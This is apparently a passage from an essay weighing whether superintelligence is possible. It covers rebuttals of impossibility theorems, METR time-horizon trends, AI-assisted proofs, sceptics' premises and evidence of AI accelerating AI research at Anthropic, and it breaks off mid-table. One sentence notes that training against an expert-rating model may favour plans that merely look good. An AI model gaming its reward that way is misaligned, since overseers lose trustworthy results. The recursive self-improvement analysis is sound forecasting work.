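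Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which top systems reportedly scored near 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, along with signs that models had been trained on some of the solutions. Leading models at first scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to limit such leaks but also has longer and harder tasks. The leaks make high scores less impressive, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would have made the models look worse than they were.

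Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks can't establish their impossibility claim, since a faulty test doesn't show that an ability is absent. They still predict that machines will fail on material unlike anything in their training data. New mathematics counts against the broadest version of that prediction. *From AGI to ASI* mentions AI runs that constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. No published proof existed for a model to memorise. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics has fixed rules and that their argument is about open environments. But that would limit the argument to some kinds of work, and it wouldn't explain why machines must always fail at them.

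### The intractability theorem

van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. She draws samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation with something that a human might do in it. Her task is to find a program, below some maximum length, that beats random guessing:

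$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the program responds to a randomly drawn situation as a human might, $b$ is the number of possible behaviours, $h$ is how many of them a human might show in that situation, and $n$ is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If humans might do 8 of 256 possible things, guessing works about 3 percent of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. This standard is extremely low, and Ingenia may fail to meet it on most attempts, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

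According to the theorem, the problem is nonetheless intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. More precisely, the problem is "NP-hard". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates NP-hardness with the problem of colouring a map in three colours so that no neighbouring territories match. A fast method for that problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. The theorem relies on the assumption, which computer scientists generally share, that no such method exists.

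The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. An earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara shows that it is intractable to tell which. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it several times on the puzzle's samples and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If the best program clearly beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed. Otherwise, she would know that there almost certainly wasn't one. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, which is impossible, so she can't have a fast learning method.

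van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They think this holds even more strongly in the real world, where the data are worse than Ingenia's.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the symbol $\mathcal{D}$. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those samples without contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, but computer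 scientists have known that for decades. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can learn to reverse it.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "image recognition". The otherwise unchanged proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

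Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and speakers mostly obey grammar. A learning method can also have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others, that suits that structure. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a close precedent, a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest. They proved that it is NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check) to decide whether a tiny neural network, with two hidden units and one output, can fit a given set of examples. The theorem concerns the worst case, and developers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. But it also shows that the existence of good parameters is no reason to expect training to find them.

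Guerzhoy's rebuttal succeeds. It also undermines the claim that Ingenia's perfect data make her problem easier than the real one, because the proof requires her method to cope with any distribution, which is harder than learning from people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can feasibly learn human-like behaviour. Someone might still repair the theorem, but they would need either to give a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" or to show that some interesting part of what people do is as unlearnable as the output of a hash function.

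Even if repaired, the theorem would not rule out other routes to machine intelligence, because it covers only learning to act like a human from samples of human behaviour. Chess programs became far better than people without playing like them, and brain emulation would start from a brain's structure instead of a person's behaviour.

### Is there one scale to be higher on?

The discussion so far has assumed that "more intelligent than a human" means something. After hearing Chalmers present his argument in a talk, a critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complained that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His published paper does define them, but the definitions assume a measure of intelligence that applies to any system, and he acknowledges that many people doubt there is one.

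We can identify superintelligence by comparing machines with people within each domain, without such a measure. If a machine is far better than the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best negotiators at negotiation, and so on through nearly every domain, we don't need to decide how much each domain counts. The objection is much stronger in mixed cases. If a machine is far ahead of people in sixty domains and far behind in forty, we can't rank it above or below them overall without choosing how to weight the domains.

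Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*, have proposed a set of weights. In standard notation, their score for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over every task $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect on the task, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable because, as Guerzhoy notes in discussing the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, could not run on any real computer, though real programs can approximate it.

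This gives a single scale with plenty of room above humans. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, and a critic can reasonably ask why success in every imaginable simple world should be the measure of intelligence in this one. *From AGI to ASI* uses the score to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, not to rank actual systems.

Chalmers responds to the objection by dropping the word "intelligence" and talking about particular abilities, such as programming or scientific reasoning. The question then is whether improving one ability also improves the others. He accepts that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines, and he finds it easier to believe that skill at designing AI correlates with skill at science than with happiness.

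Superintelligence could still be possible even if intelligence consists of separate abilities. If separate machines could each surpass people in one domain, a builder could try connecting them. This would fail only if the domains need to share more information than the connections can carry, or if excelling at one thing interferes with another. *From AGI to ASI* discusses a possible conflict of the second kind, which it credits to N. Lawrence. People communicate far more slowly than they think, which may force them to form deep, general ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange data at enormous speed might never need such ideas, and so might never develop them. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human concepts to some extent, and a designer could deliberately restrict a machine's communication, but nobody yet knows whether either would be enough.

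## Whether today's methods are enough

Superintelligence could be possible in principle even if current methods can't produce it. The agnostic in the worked example had a credence of only 0.2 to 0.7 that current methods are enough, and she was far more confident that superintelligence is possible.

### Steady gains and no known ceiling

The case that today's methods are enough rests mainly on their past results. For years, more computing power has lowered prediction error along a fairly smooth curve. Reinforcement learning then gave developers a second way to turn computing power into ability, and nobody has shown where either stops producing gains. The argument assumes that a method that has kept working will continue to work, and it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

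The best-known figures are for the time horizon. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Horizons used to double every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

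Forecasters have struggled to keep pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

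The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis and included the uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

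At 3.6 months per doubling, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in spring 2028. But METR points out that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential, so the same data would also fit growth that is about to slow.

Progress may also slow because developers can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of the 1.1 figures, attributes the recent speed to the rapid rise in this spending. A developer that spends 1 percent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending fiftyfold by raising the share to half. After that, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The analysis predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure doesn't show a slowdown, but a trend line fitted over several years would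 show one only after a delay.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottleneck that would stop progress at the company from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

All this makes it reasonable to expect more progress from the same methods, but it is much weaker evidence that they will lead to superintelligence, because the scaling formula predicts average error on text and the time horizon mostly covers software. A method could improve on both measures for another decade and still lack something that superintelligence requires.

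### The 2026 proofs

The most impressive single results are in mathematics. OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, shows that a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

How much of that proof came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea very quickly. If OpenAI is right, people chose the problem and set up the agents but contributed much less of the mathematics. Terence Tao (2026) reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blow-up with no outside force,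 produced with heavy help from AI.

The human part is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A 76,000-line version followed five days later. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

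These results don't show that such systems can decide what is worth proving, since people picked the targets and, at least for the Riemann hypothesis, guided the early work. A computer could also check every line of the proofs, and very little other work can be checked that way.

### What a sceptic has to show

The case against sufficiency has three premises, and it needs all of them:

- Superintelligence requires a certain ability.
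- Current methods can't supply that ability.
- Nothing that current methods do supply can take its place.

One ability that satisfied all three premises would be enough. Sceptics usually focus on the second premise and give too little attention to the third. Chess programs searched millions of positions instead of relying on a grandmaster's feel for the game.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means picking up knowledge and skills during use and keeping them, as the trainee accountant does. Today's agents can do this only by keeping notes. The first premise seems to hold here, because much of what the trainee learns is specific to one firm and won't be included in pretraining on public text.

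The second premise is weaker. The mathematics of neural networks doesn't require the parameters to stay fixed, and a company could train its model every night on that day's work. But training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier (researchers call this catastrophic forgetting), and one company's daily records are very little data by the usual standards of training.

An agent might keep notes instead of training every night. If the trainee reads, hears and writes 5,000 words an hour, that comes to ten million words in a working year of 2,000 hours. An agent could store them all and, unlike the trainee, reread them exactly and share them with every other copy of itself. But it would have to find the relevant notes when it needed them, and the trainee may never put some of what she learns into words, such as which client's "urgent" requests can wait a few days.

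METR's time horizon is little evidence about continual learning, because METR's human testers start without background knowledge, just as the agents do. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for a year might need twenty minutes. The comparison therefore removes the advantage that continual learning gives people, and the horizon could rise rapidly without any progress on continual learning. Sceptics have a stronger case about continual learning than about the other abilities they name.

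### Learning from few examples

A leading model trains on trillions of tokens, while a child hears perhaps a hundred million words before adolescence. The model needs roughly ten thousand times as much language, or more. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which also learns law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, and has to be trained only once. How quickly a trained model learns something new matters more. Models can often follow a pattern after seeing a few examples in their instructions, with no change to their parameters.

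Reinforcement learning needs much more data, because a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail. In the earlier example, nine of sixty-four attempts at a program passed the tests, so the training software could favour those nine. If a model solves a harder exercise only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of sixty-four passes is about 0.6 percent. Developers can get round this with more attempts, or with easier exercises that lead up to the hard one.

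A model that learns slowly can make up for it with more practice when practice is easy to get. It can write a million programs, but it can't treat a million patients with a disease that only twelve people have had. Much of what people most want from a superintelligence, such as handling a new epidemic or an unprecedented diplomatic crisis, is more like treating the rare disease. Simulations would help only as far as somebody already understands what to simulate.

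Goldfeder and colleagues put this ability at the centre of their February 2026 paper. They want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They also expect specialised AIs to outperform general ones, because tasks with little in common compete for a network's limited capacity. An AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry, for example, probably won't predict protein structures as well as a specialist.

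Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that the underlying argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They are right about that, but their case for specialists is weak evidence against superintelligence, since a company could connect many specialists, as they recommend. Their proposal to measure speed of learning is more useful. A yearly record of how many examples leading models need to learn an unfamiliar job would be direct evidence on the second premise, but they report no results from such a measure.

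### Judgement without quick feedback

Someone who chooses a research direction may wait two years to find out whether it was a good one. At that rate, she gets five results in ten years, each depending partly on luck. Reinforcement learning works badly with so little feedback, and sceptics conclude that it won't produce good judgement.

METR's November update tested this more directly than the earlier task sets did. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It also asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. The summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

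Those two statements are in tension, but both could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would use. On that reading, the models are weak at this work but have improved quickly. However, a move from one verbal grade to another within a year is weak evidence of a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to verify to remain difficult to establish.

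The companies' own descriptions fit this picture. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit METR's summary of these tests.

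However, people get the same slow feedback, and some of them still acquire good judgement, partly by learning from other people's successes and failures. A model can read about far more of these than any person can. Developers can also train a second model to predict how experts would rate a plan, and use its ratings as the reward. This gives quick feedback, but training may then favour plans that merely look good to experts. The method also needs some further step to produce a superintelligence, which is supposed to be far better than the experts. The sceptic has a strong case that current systems lack this ability, but a much weaker one that current methods can't supply it.

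### Models of the physical world

Another complaint is that text-predicting networks don't understand what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table. Goldfeder and colleagues think AI needs a *world model*, an internal model of how a situation changes, so that it can simulate actions before taking them. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and they want the network to predict compressed descriptions of a scene instead of tokens or pixels.

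A film of the glass shows why. Nobody can predict where each splinter will land, so a network that has to predict every pixel spends much of its effort on detail that it can't get right. The alternative trains two networks together to make this error small:

$$\lVert g(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is what the camera shows now, $a_t$ is the action, and $x_{t+1}$ is what the camera shows next. The network $f$ compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and $g$ predicts the next list from the current one and the action. The list can record that the glass has broken and leave out the splinters. The error would also be zero if $f$ turned every picture into the same list, so designers have to add something to prevent this.

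Current models are weak at visual perception. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. This fits METR's earlier finding of much shorter time horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and it suggests that longer reasoning can't fully make up for poor perception.

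But the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had also based the exam's questions on ones that some model had already got wrong, so failures were bound to be more common than in ordinary use. The exam is evidence that vision lags behind language, but it gives little reason to think current methods can't improve vision.

The first premise must also be stated carefully. Superintelligence, as defined here, covers cognitive work, so it doesn't require the ability to handle objects. That work includes engineering, but an agent can check whether a bridge will stand with the same software engineers use. Software can't replace hands-on work in places nobody has modelled, such as a cluttered kitchen or a collapsed mine.

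Goldfeder and colleagues are also closer to current practice than their criticism suggests. They acknowledge that pretraining on the next token is already self-supervised learning. They say only that world models "may" help, and they don't insist on one architecture.

### Reliability

Goldfeder and colleagues repeat an older argument of LeCun's about errors. If a model has a chance $e$ of going wrong at each step, and one wrong step ruins the answer, its chance of getting through $n$ steps is

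$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, a hundred steps succeed 37 percent of the time and a thousand steps almost never.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent notices and fixes 95 percent of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, and a hundred steps succeed 95 percent of the time. The first Riemann proof was 17 million lines long. With one fatal error per million lines, it would have had about one chance in 24 million of being right. It was right because Lean rejects faulty steps, which lets the system try again. LeCun's argument still largely holds where no such checker exists.

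On the same exam, the average for the five best models dropped to 86 percent when Kelly and colleagues required consistently right answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance and hide its worst. The drop needn't reflect deep confusion, since a model that made random mistakes 3 percent of the time would answer correctly five times in a row about 86 percent of the time. But people found these questions easy, and an accountant who made mistakes that often on easy questions would lose her clients.

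Running several copies and taking a majority vote would remove many random errors. If three independent copies were each right 86 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. Voting doesn't fix mistakes that every copy makes, and in METR's tests GPT-5 failed many tasks of about two hours on every attempt. Reliability therefore seems to be more a result of how well a system can check its own work than a separate missing ability, and how well it can check depends on whether the work is verifiable.

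### From checkable tasks to ordinary work

The argument that today's methods are enough depends on whether success on verifiable tasks carries over to other tasks. A model that learns to break a proof into parts, notice a dead end and start again may do the same with a business plan. Or it may learn skills that work only when a test can confirm that the task is finished.

METR concedes that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design can't support the conclusions people draw from it.

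Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the size of the difference by comparing benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. METR hasn't measured every model, so he estimates the benchmark horizons from the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80 percent success, the estimates for matched models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

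*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) agrees with Naam on the direction. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Company figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) show that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

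The ratios are less certain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier task set, so an estimate of 26.7 hours is beyond what that set could reliably measure. The ratios also depend on the choice of 80 percent as the success rate. If OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46 percent of the time on tasks of about three hours, METR's formula gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly two and a quarter hours. With METR's usual curve for the benchmark, the gap at 50 percent success is then still very large, at about sixtyfold.

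Naam also responds to critics who say that some of the tasks may be impossible. That objection is stronger than it may seem. The invented model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. If 15 percent of the tasks that staff assign were impossible, perhaps because the bug they describe doesn't exist, the model would have to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from two hours to about 24 minutes, even though the model would be no less capable.

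Whether today's methods are enough depends most on whether the gap is stable. If performance on ordinary work improves as fast as performance on the benchmarks, a 133-fold gap amounts to a delay of about seven doublings, or 25 months. METR's comparison across domains supports this possibility, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

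Five months is a short period, and according to OpenAI's September report, agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. Staff who trust an agent more give it harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as the agent improved. Still, Naam's data bear more directly on the question than any benchmark does. The agnostic should move well down within her range of 0.2 to 0.7 if the gap keeps widening for another two years on a fixed set of internal tasks, and up if the gap holds steady while horizons keep doubling.

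### What counts as a current method

In 2023, "scaling language models" meant more text, bigger networks and some training on human preferences. A critic who said then that scaling would never be enough may have been right, but companies have since added reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason step by step. This method came to prominence in 2024, and much of the progress since then has depended on it.

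The same thing can happen again, so it helps to say which version of the claim is under discussion:

| Change | Scaling language models, as people meant it in 2023 | Current methods, as of December 2026 | Open to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More text and a bigger network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that keep better notes | No | Yes | Yes |
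| Nightly updates to the parameters | No | Unclear | Yes |
| World models that predict compressed scenes | No | No | Yes |

Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the field has concentrated on one kind of model and that "homogeneity kills research". But two of the alternatives they recommend, Genie 2 and Dreamer 4, came from Google DeepMind, and a third, JEPA, came from Meta while LeCun worked there. If world models turn out to be what current methods lack, the same companies could use them.

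Much apparent disagreement comes from comparing claims from different columns. About three quarters of the researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That view belongs in the first or second column, depending on what each person counted as current, and someone can hold it while expecting the companies to succeed. Enthusiasts err in the other direction when they stretch "current methods" to include whatever the companies do next. Any company's success would then show, by definition, that current methods were enough, so the claim that they are enough predicts nothing.

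Fixing a date for "today's methods" avoids both problems, though it leaves some hard cases. For example, training a model every night on a firm's records would use the same mathematics as today's training. It would count as an ordinary refinement if it needed only more computing power and careful tuning, but as a new idea if it depended on a new rule for preserving earlier learning, and researchers in 2026 would not have recognised that rule as a version of what they were doing.

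Suppose a company built a superintelligence in 2033 with such a rule. A sceptic who had said that the methods of 2026 were not enough would have been right, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that the company would fail.

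## Whether AI can find the missing methods itself

A company whose methods fall short could have its AI systems look for whatever is missing. A system doesn't need an ability in order to help discover how to build it, so whether this would work is a separate question from whether current methods are enough. For example, an agent that can't learn on the job could still search for the imagined rule for preserving earlier learning. It could propose a rule, train a small network on one task and then on another, and measure how much the network retains of the first. Each test might take an hour, and a company could run thousands at once.

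This possibility matters most to people who doubt current methods. Suppose the agnostic adds another invented credence of 0.05 to 0.3 that, if current methods aren't enough, research done largely by AI will find what is missing and produce superintelligence within ten years. Her overall range rises from 4–40 percent to about 8–48 percent. The low end doubles because it comes from the committee members who doubt current methods most.

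### The feedback loop

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

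The argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one that designed it. Suppose the first redesign is a 10 percent improvement, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine would design a better one forever, but none would be more than about 21 percent better than the original.

Progress accelerates only if each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next gain. A simple model makes this exact:

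$$g = c\,\frac{E^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

Here $S$ is the quality of AI software, $g$ is its growth rate, $E$ is effective research labour, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and $E$ rises in proportion to $S$, then $g$ is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress then speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller.

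*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a model with the same ingredients, and cites estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and five doublings take about 13 months. If $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$ by 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and five doublings take over four years. The model omits limits on computing power and data by design, so it probably overstates the speed of the fast case.

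### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

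METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI benchmark index, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It is therefore fairly clear that progress sped up, but much less clear that it doubled.

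METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this estimate into a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. People were still closely involved. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

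The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another cause in November 2026, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Its pace would then stay high, as OpenAI's did, so Anthropic's continued fast progress is consistent with this explanation. dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

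METR may well have seen evidence that distinguishes between these explanations, but readers can't see it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can argue about the published benchmark trend, but they can't check why METR thinks AI is the main cause or why it sees no bottleneck ahead, the two judgements that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

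In one case, the hidden evidence did point to faster progress than the public evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

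### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the pace really has doubled because of AI, AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. She took no part in her employer's assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

She starts by treating a model's capability as the product of two things: the computing power used in training and the "compute multipliers", meaning better algorithms that get more out of each unit of it. The growth rates of two multiplied quantities add up. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. When overall progress becomes $s$ times as fast, algorithmic progress must become $m$ times as fast, where

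$$m = s + (s-1)\,\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

and $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the old growth rates of computing power and of algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally, a doubling of overall progress needs algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, the figure is 2.5. Cotra settles on 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. This step assumes that a doubled slope on a benchmark index means doubled growth in the underlying capability.

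The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so thinking faster is only part of finding better algorithms. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

$R$ is research output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is computing power for experiments, and $a$ is the weight on labour. She assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so $a$ is one half and output rises with the square root of labour. Multiplying output by 2 to 3 without extra computing power then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

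Cotra's last step accounts for easy ideas running out. Faster progress uses them up sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. She thinks the necessary speedup may be about tenfold after several months, though this is a judgement she calls very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That would help much more than having ten times as many researchers, because people in large teams duplicate work and wait for each other.

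Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about a twelvefold speedup, and Cotra is struck by the agreement, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Output counts aren't much better evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

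The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If computing power for experiments matters twice as much as labour, $a$ is one third, and the required speedup is the cube of $m$ instead of its square. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. This table applies the first two steps to several of METR's estimates, assuming that computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress:

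| Overall pace, compared with before | Labour speedup if labour matters twice as much | If both matter equally | If experiments matter twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
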